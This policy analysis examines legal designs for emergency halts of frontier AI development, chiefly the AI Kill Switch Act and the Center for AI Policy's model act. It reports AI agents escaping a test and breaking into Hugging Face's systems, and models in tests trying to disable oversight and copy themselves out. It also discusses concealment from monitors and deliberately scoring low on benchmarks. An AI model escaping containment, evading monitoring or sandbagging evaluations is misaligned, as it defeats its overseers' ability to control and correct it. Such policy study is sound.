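# Standby emergency powers to halt frontier AI development

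## What a standby power is and how one is built

A standby power is a legal power that a legislature grants in advance and that an official can use only after finding that a stated condition exists. Governments hold such powers for epidemics, failing banks, unsafe aircraft and attacks on the electric grid. Some lawmakers, scholars and campaigners now want US authorities to have one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If a defined danger appeared, officials could issue a halt order, a binding order to stop or limit the training, internal use or public operation of an AI system.

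A standby power is enacted before an emergency but can be used only once someone judges that the danger has arrived. Ordinary regulation applies all the time. California, for instance, requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents whether or not there is an emergency. A permanent ban also applies all the time, so nobody has to judge whether the danger has arrived. A law drafted during a crisis may contain the same powers as a standby law, but legislators have little time to think about abuse and may not finish soon enough. Standby legislation lets them debate the risk of abuse beforehand, but they must describe a danger they have not yet seen.

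### Why some people want one for AI

The main argument for legislating in advance is that AI progress could outpace the legislative process. AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones. If the systems did most of that research themselves, each improvement would bring the next one sooner, and progress that used to take years might take months. Writers on AI call this hypothesized acceleration an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether it will happen, but a legislature that began drafting only once it was clearly under way could easily finish too late.

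Safety law has usually followed a disaster, often after a long delay. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous activity, gives the example of the 1976 chemical release at Seveso, Italy, which led to a European directive in 1982. A six-year delay is tolerable for chemical plants because they change slowly. Perez argues that courts and agencies can stop a system once its harm is visible, but are poorly equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds before they can build a record of evidence. Some people in the industry also worry about pace. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

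One weakness of this argument is that a standby power works only if someone can detect its trigger (the event or condition that must exist before anyone may use it). Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, Perez points out that a more capable system may avoid only the grabs for power that people would catch, so fewer warning signs would not prove that the danger had fallen. People may also see the harm without knowing whose system caused it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced it to its own test only days later. Until then, a government with a halt order ready would not have known where to send it. Someone who expects AI progress to stay gradual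 can also reasonably reply that Congress should legislate in the usual way instead of leaving a power in place that a government could misuse.

### The seven parts

Whatever the danger, the drafters of a standby power have to settle the same seven things:

1. The trigger.
2. The decider: who judges whether the trigger exists, and who gives the orders.
3. The finding: the official determination, usually written, that the trigger exists.
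4. The permitted measures: what the decider may order, and whom the orders bind.
5. The duration: when an order lapses and what it takes to renew it.
6. Review: who can check or overturn the decision.
7. The conditions for restarting: what must be true, and who must certify it, before the halted activity resumes.

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act is a compact example of a standby power. In its procedural rules for the section, the U.S. Department of Energy (2018) explained that Congress enacted it as part of the FAST Act, a surface transportation law, to protect the country's power infrastructure.

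The trigger is a "grid security emergency," which the U.S. Code defines by both cause and effect. The cause must be a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by solar activity), or a direct physical attack. A blackout caused by a heat wave does not qualify, however severe it is. The event must also have significant adverse effects on the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The definition covers the "occurrence or imminent danger" of these events and effects, so the President can act before any disruption occurs.

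The President gives the Secretary of Energy a written finding, and the Secretary then issues the orders. Under the department's rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the emergency counts as "declared" when the President hands over the finding. Section 215A sets no standard of proof for that finding. This process resembles a concurrence requirement, a rule that two separate officials must agree before either can use a power, but it is a weak one because the President can dismiss the Secretary.

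Congress gave the Secretary broad discretion to order whatever is "necessary in the judgment of the Secretary" to protect or restore reliability, with or without notice or a hearing. The order may apply to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure and to the bodies that enforce reliability standards. The Secretary must first consult Canada, Mexico, the industry and other agencies, but only "to the extent practicable." This is an immediately effective order, meaning that it binds at once and any hearing or appeal comes afterwards.

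The time limits in Section 215A are much stricter. An order expires after 15 days at most. The Secretary can reissue it for another 15, but only if the President determines in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still needed. The section doesn't cap the number of renewals, so an order could in principle run for years.

The section provides for little review. The President must promptly give the relevant congressional committees the contents of the determination and the justification for it. The section creates a special route to court for disputes over which grid information the government may keep confidential, but not for challenges to emergency orders, so a company would have to challenge an order under general law.

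Grid emergency orders set no conditions for restarting, and they hardly need to, because their aim is to keep electricity flowing and operators return to their usual practice when an order lapses. An AI halt is different because a dangerous model is just as dangerous after the order lapses. The emergency law that Perez proposes for AI would require each order to specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. Each order would also state its reasons and lapse after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. Affected companies would get prompt review.

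Section 215A also covers the costs and legal liability of obeying an order. Companies that prudently incur substantial costs in complying, and cannot recover them through rates or prices, get a separate mechanism for recovering them. Obeying an order does not count as a violation of the Federal Power Act's other rules, though a company that complies in a grossly negligent way can still be sued. These provisions matter because a company that expects to bear the losses and face lawsuits has a strong reason to resist an order.

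A standby power can become law well before officials have a procedure for using it. Congress gave the department 180 days from December 4, 2015 to write rules that would let it use this power quickly, but the final rule came out in January 2018, about nineteen months late.

### What a halt would stop

"Halting AI" can mean at least four different things, and a proposal that does not pick among them is hard to assess.

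| Object of the halt | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Customers' use of the model | Use by the company's own staff and agents; training |
| Internal use | Use of the model inside the company, including for AI research | Customers' use of released models |
| A training run | The computation that produces or improves a model | Every model already finished |
| A data center | Everything running in the building, including unrelated customers' work | Copies of the model elsewhere |

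Internal use and training runs matter most to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, because that is where AI systems would be improving AI systems. Halting only public access might even free computing capacity for research. A halt can also cover only some of the activities involving a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached OpenAI's highest risk level for cyberattacks. Perez reports that the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, while development continued.

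Any of these halts requires intervening in more than one place. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the developer stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. None of the laws Perez surveyed covers the servers, the processors, or the power supply.

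A badly executed stop can also kill people. In July 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, responded to a fire on a parked oil train by shutting down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and forty-seven people died. Regulators then introduced rules for securing stopped trains. A halt order for AI would need similar rules wherever hospitals or utilities depended on the system.

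### The legal ideas a design has to reckon with

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute, a grant lawyers call a delegation. An emergency does not replace the need for a delegation. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills to avert a wartime strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized the seizure.

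The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate. Since 1928, federal courts have required the statute to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide how the power is used. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court last struck down federal statutes for failing it in the 1930s, and in 2025 it rejected a nondelegation challenge to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A statute modeled on section 215A, with a defined emergency and a stated purpose, would very probably survive, although several justices have called for a stricter test.

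The major questions doctrine is the more serious obstacle today. It requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on it to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation away from coal, which the agency had based on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act. Stopping a leading AI company's training runs would quite likely qualify as such a decision, so an agency that tried it under a law written for another purpose would be very vulnerable to legal challenge. The agency would be much safer if Congress had explicitly granted the power, which is perhaps the best legal argument for a dedicated statute.

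Even an agency with clear authority to order a halt must justify it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious," which in practice means that the agency must examine the relevant evidence and connect it to what it did. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under that Act, so what a court can examine depends on who orders the halt. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters," because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. An order halting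 every frontier developer after an accident at one of them would invite the same objection.

### The law as it stands

Perez's count of existing stopping rules for AI, published in October 2026, is the widest. He examined forty instruments whose core task is to govern AI: laws and other government measures from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, international agreements, technical standards, and companies' safety frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. A provision counted if it gave someone the power to order an interruption of a system or service, or a duty to carry out such an interruption or make it possible. Measures against a single user did not count. Only seven of the forty instruments contained a binding requirement of this kind.

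Seven out of forty is less stark than it sounds, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots and nine more are technical standards or voluntary frameworks, which nobody would expect to contain a binding halt power. Perez also concedes that his list is probably incomplete. But the seven are limited too. California's entry requires a provider to revoke a license within 96 hours if the licensee has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. China's two mainly control information services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a way to stop them, but no public authority may use it.

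Korea comes closest to having a standby power. The head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The provision specifies when it applies, who can invoke it and what they can request, but it sets no time limit and no conditions for restarting. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government could handle a real emergency. Vietnam's authorities can require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident.

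Perez also studied 1,213 reported cases of AI harm, each coded independently by two language models. In about 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system. When a stop was possible but didn't happen, legal authority was usually missing, except in cases involving physical harms or autonomous systems, which usually lacked the technical means. The database collects cases where something went wrong, so it was likely to include few successful stops, and a coding rule that classed deepfakes as legal gaps raised the share of cases attributed to missing legal authority.

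The survey found no AI-specific US law that lets a public authority halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to act on them. When the federal government moved against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an export-control directive. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House that July, would create a power over running systems, but Congress has not passed it.

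## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a frontier AI system after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

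The bill would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Part of the section is ordinary regulation that would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down at all times. The rest is a standby power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would carry out both parts through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The text that Lieu's office published is dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced, so the introduced version may differ in places.

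### Which companies and systems it covers

A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. Those prices apply even if a company owns its data centers and has lower costs. The draft doesn't specify whether to count only the final training run or also the experiments that led up to it.

A "covered entity" must meet three tests. It must operate such a system or a product that incorporates one. It must make the technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. And it and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

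In the revenue test, "such technology" could mean one model or all of a company's qualifying systems together. The first reading is a poor fit for an industry that replaces its products so often. A new model would have no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not cover its developer during the months when people know least about the model. The second reading avoids this problem.

Developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are another doubtful case. A download is not obviously a "hosted service," and either way, a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's machines.

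CISA could fix some of this. The department would have to update the definitions of the companies and the systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems, how developers release the weights, and the need to cover work that could advance AI in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says the agency would also decide which security incidents the bill covers, but under the published draft Congress would set that list.

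### The permanent duty to be able to stop

Within 90 days, the department would also have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

This duty would probably change little at the leading companies. Antena 3's Romanian news report *Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur* says that, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, most AI labs already have ways to turn their systems off, though lawmakers may need to make such a mechanism compulsory. A legal duty would stop a company from letting its mechanism decay, but the draft requires no drills or outside tests to show that the mechanism works.

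When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework," a range of responses from slowing a model down, to disabling one of its capabilities, to shutting it down completely. The framework includes moving any operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The sponsors promised in their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the act would "authorize and establish" the graduated framework, but under the draft the Secretary would only have to consider the framework and could leave it out of the rule.

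Companies would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. That is slow for an emergency law. California's deadline for the most urgent incidents is 24 hours.

### What counts as an incident

The draft lists four kinds of covered incident:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down, or interference with one. The saboteur need not be the AI system, so an employee who blocked a shutdown would apparently count.
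2. Conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering its own safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

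None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The draft defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but it doesn't define "other structured testing."

The list is broad because only unintended conduct has to reach a threshold of harm. An AI agent that hid a trivial mistake from its monitor would meet the definition of concealment, even though shutting down a company's main product over it would be an overreaction. The main protection against this is the later requirement that an order be proportionate.

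The Secretary can also issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred," whereas the grid emergency law extends to imminent danger. If investigators found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but nobody had yet tried, the Secretary could not issue an order. Some supporters describe a more preventive power. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the press release that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm." The words "credible risk" appear in the draft only in the passage on what the Secretary should consider when writing the shutdown rule. However, the Secretary would not always have to wait for deaths, because incidents of concealment or loss of control can be early warnings.

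### From the finding to the order

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding, but they only advise, and the Secretary does not need their agreement. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, instead described all three officials as having authority to step in. The draft sets no standard of proof and requires no written finding before the order is issued. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress afterwards, but the draft sets no deadline.

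An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out. The words "may include" allow other measures, but an order to stop a training run, which is not on the list, would risk a lawsuit.

The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of its operation), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks this by audit, inspection or other forensic means.

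A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not rule within five days, the request is automatically denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, which is a clearer route to court than the grid law offers. It could argue that the event was not a covered incident or that the order was disproportionate. The draft gives the court no timetable and no standard of review, but the usual "arbitrary" or "capricious" test would probably apply because the Secretary heads an agency.

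The draft puts no limit on how long an order lasts. It has no renewal procedure, no conditions for restarting, and no official responsible for certifying that a system is safe to turn back on. If a company repaired its model three weeks after a shutdown, the 48 hours for reconsideration would already have passed. The company could still write to the Secretary, but the Secretary would have no deadline for replying and no criteria to apply. The draft lacks the grid law's 15-day limit, as well as its provisions on recovering costs and on protecting companies that obey from liability.

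The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and a hearing. The higher maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would pay less in fines than it would lose in revenue from a full shutdown. The bigger threat to such a company is probably a lawsuit by the Attorney General, who could seek "appropriate relief" in a federal district court.

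### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), citing OpenAI's disclosure, reports that the test involved the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that the two models reached solutions to the test in Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

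The sponsors' press release claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" this incident, but it may well not. OpenAI called the event part of an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing, so Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The published draft's date shows that the exclusion was written at least eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which helps explain the mismatch.

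A government lawyer could still argue that what the agents did inside another company's systems was not red-teaming, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the draft does not define the phrase "other structured testing." OpenAI's evaluation was structured, and the break-in grew directly out of it. A court could go either way, but OpenAI's reading is more natural.

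The definition of loss of control poses a further difficulty because it requires the system to pursue a goal nobody intended. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the system involved in the incident as one "that was directed to do something, and then did it." On that view, the system pursued its assigned goal and only its means were unauthorized. The Secretary would have to reply that escaping the test environment amounted to altering a safety restriction, or that breaking into another company was a goal in its own right.

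Even with clear authority, an order would have come after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to report. The bill would have helped mainly afterwards, through the preserved records and the government audit.

Some exclusion for testing is necessary because red-teamers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as a reportable incident. But the exclusion also prevents much of the evidence that supporters cite from triggering an order. In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks, pointed to advanced models that tried in controlled tests to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Congress could fix most of the problem by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

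The press release also claims that the bill addresses the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. Roll Call reported that the episode began when the government learned of a way around one model's safeguards. An exploitable weakness is not an incident that "has occurred," so the Secretary probably could not have used this bill then either.

### A model that never leaves the company

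Suppose a company finishes a powerful new model but doesn't offer it to customers. The company runs thousands of copies internally to write code, design experiments and train a successor, and research speeds up enough to begin an intelligence explosion.

The model easily passes the $100 million computing test, but it earns nothing and no third party can use it. If the company has no other product, it is not a covered entity and the bill doesn't apply to it. If the company also sells older models, it is less clear whether the bill covers this one. The draft puts the third-party test in the definition of the company and defines the technology by computing cost alone, although Broadband Breakfast wrote that "covered systems are those offered to third parties." The government could argue that a company that qualifies through its released models is covered for all its expensive ones, including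 those it keeps to itself. The company would answer that it is covered only if it offers "such technology" to third parties, and that the phrase means the model at issue. CISA could settle the point by rule, and the instruction to consider activities that could advance AI in national security would support a broad definition.

Settling it would not be enough, because nothing in this scenario is a covered incident. The model is doing what its developer wants, and it has not hurt anyone, hidden anything or disobeyed an instruction. However fast the research went, the Secretary would have no finding to make, and CISA cannot add rapid self-improvement to the list of incidents. If the model did conceal something, an order to stop inference could halt its internal use, but it is unclear whether an order could also stop the training of its successor, because the draft doesn't mention that measure.

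The bill therefore addresses AI systems that misbehave, mostly after release, and would do little about an intelligence explosion that went according to plan. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who supports the bill, called it a great step but said that the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI needed more work.

A legislature can write a trigger that covers internal research. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed requiring companies to disclose the computing power they devote to automated research and allowing authorities to restrict it if it posed catastrophic risks, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. His proposal also includes training runs among the things a company must be ready to stop.

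### Objections and replies

Thierer told Reason it was "very unlikely" that officials could use such a bill immediately to deal with cyber intrusions, and the Hugging Face incident supports his view. Supporters mostly respond by defending the other half of the bill, which requires that companies be able to shut down their systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law guarantees that a company can shut down its own system when it malfunctions or escapes control. That is a good reason to require a shutdown mechanism but a weaker reason to let the Homeland Security Secretary order its use. The poll in the press release found that 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show who they think should control it.

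Thierer also objects that regulation creates "a false baseline of safety," with companies meeting the legal minimum instead of competing to do better. He fears that American developers will fall behind Chinese ones, as the American drone industry did under years of approvals and paperwork. The drone comparison is loose, because this bill does not require approval before a release. Moran maintains that AI should keep advancing under human control. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and another supporter, predicts that developers who can reliably stop their agents will ship faster and win customers in high-stakes markets. If he is right, they have a commercial reason to build the mechanism even without the bill.

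Abuse is the more serious worry. Thierer thinks a government switch over any information technology is "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and he raises First Amendment concerns. Reason compares the bill with the "internet kill switch" of 2010, critics' nickname for a cyber emergency bill from Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins. Congress never enacted the 2010 bill, partly because people feared that concentrated control over the internet would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

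The comparison is only partly fair. H.R. 9917 targets one company's system after a listed incident, and each company would hold its own switch, so an attacker would have no central mechanism to seize. But concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if they cause no harm, and an order has no end date. Companies must also be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to violate the law or a company's terms of service. The draft doesn't clearly oblige companies to suspend those users outside an emergency, and it doesn't explain why a cabinet secretary should be concerned with terms of service. A time limit and a ban on orders based on lawful speech would answer much of this objection without weakening the power in a real emergency.

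A shutdown would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) asked how businesses that depend on a model would keep operating. The draft's only firm protection for them is a notice, which may arrive after the service has stopped. Foreign customers also have reason for concern. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cited a Reuters report, published the day before the bill's introduction, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" over technology used around the world. An act of Congress with that name could make that harder.

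Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that kill switches address the wrong danger. He was speaking about kill switches in general in September 2026, after the Senate had blocked a separate bill by Senator John Kennedy. He thinks the urgent risk is people using AI to commit attacks, above all with biological weapons. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as saying that stopping them takes "insight and records of what's being done," so he wants the government to require companies to monitor their models and keep those records. He also said that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, and that the debate showed how "nontechnical" some people were. His claim about AI systems looks a little too confident after the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents got into another company's computers on their own, although Hugging Face was able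 to stop them.

Gates does not oppose having a kill switch, and his main point shows an omission in this bill. The draft would require a company to preserve telemetry once it received an order, but not to collect any beforehand. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack, the Secretary could probably act after ten people had died, because the developer had not intended the result. Before then, the bill would not require the company or the government to look for such misuse.

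## Other proposed designs, from company-held switches to an immediate pause

H.R. 9917 would let a cabinet secretary decide whether to stop an AI system, but only after an incident. Three other proposals would give that decision to someone else. Model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would give it to a new agency and the President, who could act before any harm occurred. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave it to the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want Congress to pause advanced AI development now, until a regulator is ready.

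### The Center for AI Policy's emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy wrote its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) as a template for congressional offices to borrow from. It posted the first version in March 2024 and a revision in April 2025.

The 2024 act would attach emergency powers to a permanent licensing system. Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would sort AI systems by how much concern they raised. At first, a system would face no restrictions if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The developer of a system above that threshold would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. A system at or near the frontier, or with a capability that could pose a major security risk, would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession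 of the weights, and deployment.

The monthly test could trigger a small automatic halt. If a system scored 80 percent on any of several benchmarks, its developer would have to stop training and report the result. The halt would be fast because no official would first have to find that a danger existed. But a developer could avoid it by making the model score badly on purpose. The act would treat that as a misdemeanor, though Mowshowitz thinks it should be a felony.

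The act also has two levels of emergency power. The head of the agency, called the Administrator, could act alone for a limited time. The President could declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related national security risk, and a longer one would need Congress's approval. During a declared emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop activities related to frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. A final clause allows any other action, consistent with the act, that the Administrator considers necessary to protect against "an imminent major security risk." Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the Administrator could also destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from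 facilities, and conscript the FBI and federal marshals.

These powers clearly extend to training runs, which H.R. 9917 does not mention. They could also reach a company that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, if officials judged the risk imminent, because nothing has to have gone wrong first. The FRONTIER Act, another 2026 proposal in Congress, has a similar trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) defines this as a risk that is "present or impending."

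Licensing would also make it easier to know whom to order to stop. The agency would hold a register of high-performance AI chips and a file on every permitted training run. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it could start with a list of suspects drawn from those records. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, warned that a developer might train a frontier model without gathering specialized hardware in one place, which would make such a register less useful. Mowshowitz expects that method to stay inefficient for some time.

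Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power would commit a felony. According to Mowshowitz, the act's felonies carry prison terms of 10 to 25 years. Executives can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as they might the fines in H.R. 9917.

### How long one official could act alone

Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority." Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, disputed this in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024), writing that the powers would "lapse after 2 months without presidential approval."

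Both numbers could be right if an order could last six months with the President's approval but only two months without it. Even then, Chilson would be wrong about what one official could do alone. Green-Lowe's figure is probably more reliable because his organization wrote the act, though he had an interest in making it sound mild.

If Green-Lowe is right, the rule lets one official impose a halt at once but requires a second to agree before it can continue. The halt ends if the President does nothing, so an Administrator who overreacted could not keep the industry closed just because the White House was busy. But a well-connected company could end a halt just by persuading the President not to act. Two months is also a long time for one appointee to hold such a power. The grid law allows 15 days, and only after a presidential finding.

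### Courts, Congress and the critics

The 2024 act contains the kind of clear authorization that courts now look for under the major questions doctrine. It states that Congress intends to delegate authority over the major security risks of advanced AI, and it expressly allows the agency to make policy judgments about safety measures.

Other clauses are meant to limit the power of courts and Congress to block the agency's rules. If the agency made a rule stricter, a court could set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. This clause covers rules, so a court might still apply the ordinary "arbitrary" or "capricious" test when a company challenges an emergency order. Normally an agency may not reissue a rule that is substantially the same as one Congress has rejected, but under the act,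 changing one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent would make it a different rule. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the act, wants that provision removed.

The act also directs courts to amend any part they find unconstitutional instead of striking it down in a way that leaves the act ineffective. Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thinks the provision is good law, but he concedes that by default the American system doesn't let courts rewrite statutes. These clauses seem like a mistake, because an emergency power does not need them and they make it much easier to believe that its drafters want a power nobody can check.

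Chilson's case against the act rests partly on such clauses. He calls the emergency powers "dictatorial" and objects that the agency would be funded by the fees and fines it imposed, giving it a reason to impose them. He also says the act would govern even weather forecasting and would make open-source projects track their users. Green-Lowe replied that the act explicitly exempts forecasting models. Mowshowitz's reading is between the two, because he lists weather forecasting among the uses that would qualify for a fast-track form of under two pages. On open source, Green-Lowe answered that projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, neither of which concerns user tracking. In his letter, he didn't dispute Chilson's account of the seizures, the guards or the limits on courts.

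Mowshowitz offers the best defense of the emergency powers. He asks what critics would want the President to do after concluding that an AI system poses an imminent threat to human survival, and whether waiting for Congress to pass a law is a serious answer. He dislikes states of emergency and expects governments to invent emergencies if doing so lets them break the law. But he thinks a president would act anyway, and he would prefer a declared power to an undeclared one. This is a convincing argument for having some emergency power, but a much weaker one for a year-long moratorium with an open-ended list of measures. The democratic control he points to, periodic elections, is also a slow remedy for a company that officials have closed by mistake.

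### What the 2025 version changed

The revised act is narrower. It would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as makers of narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The dollar threshold spares small companies, but a dangerous system could fall below it as training gets cheaper.

The Center also changed how developers would get permits. Under the 2024 version, a randomly selected panel of three agency judges would have assessed each application with help from private technical evaluators. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the revised version as "permitting based on independent private audits." Outside auditors would have to confirm a system's safeguards before deployment. The agency, renamed the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audits and could demand more safeguards.

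In an emergency, the government would compensate "innocent parties," a phrase the 2025 announcement doesn't define. The Center's 2024 announcement didn't mention compensation. The phrase could cover a hospital that lost its software, or a careful developer subject to a moratorium prompted by another company's model. Like the cost recovery in the grid law, compensation would give companies less reason to resist an order. It might also make officials hesitate, since the bill for an industry-wide halt could be enormous. The 2025 announcement doesn't specify who would declare the emergency or how long it would last, so the two-month lapse in the 2024 version may no longer apply.

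### Kennedy's company-held switch

Kennedy brought his AI Emergency Button Act to the Senate in September 2026. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, quoted Kennedy as saying that anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States must give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the government would have no say.

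This design imposes a permanent duty but creates no standby power, so it is in effect H.R. 9917 without the Secretary's orders. Its burden on the economy would depend on what counts as an advanced model. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software.

Companies sometimes stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did with part of its internal work on Astra. But a company can use its switch only if it knows something is wrong, and OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion until the intrusion was over.

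Kennedy's worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving AI systems until one escapes effective human control. That would most likely happen inside a company, with a model it had not yet sold. If the duty applies only to models for sale, as his summary suggests, it would not cover this case.

### A pause that starts at once

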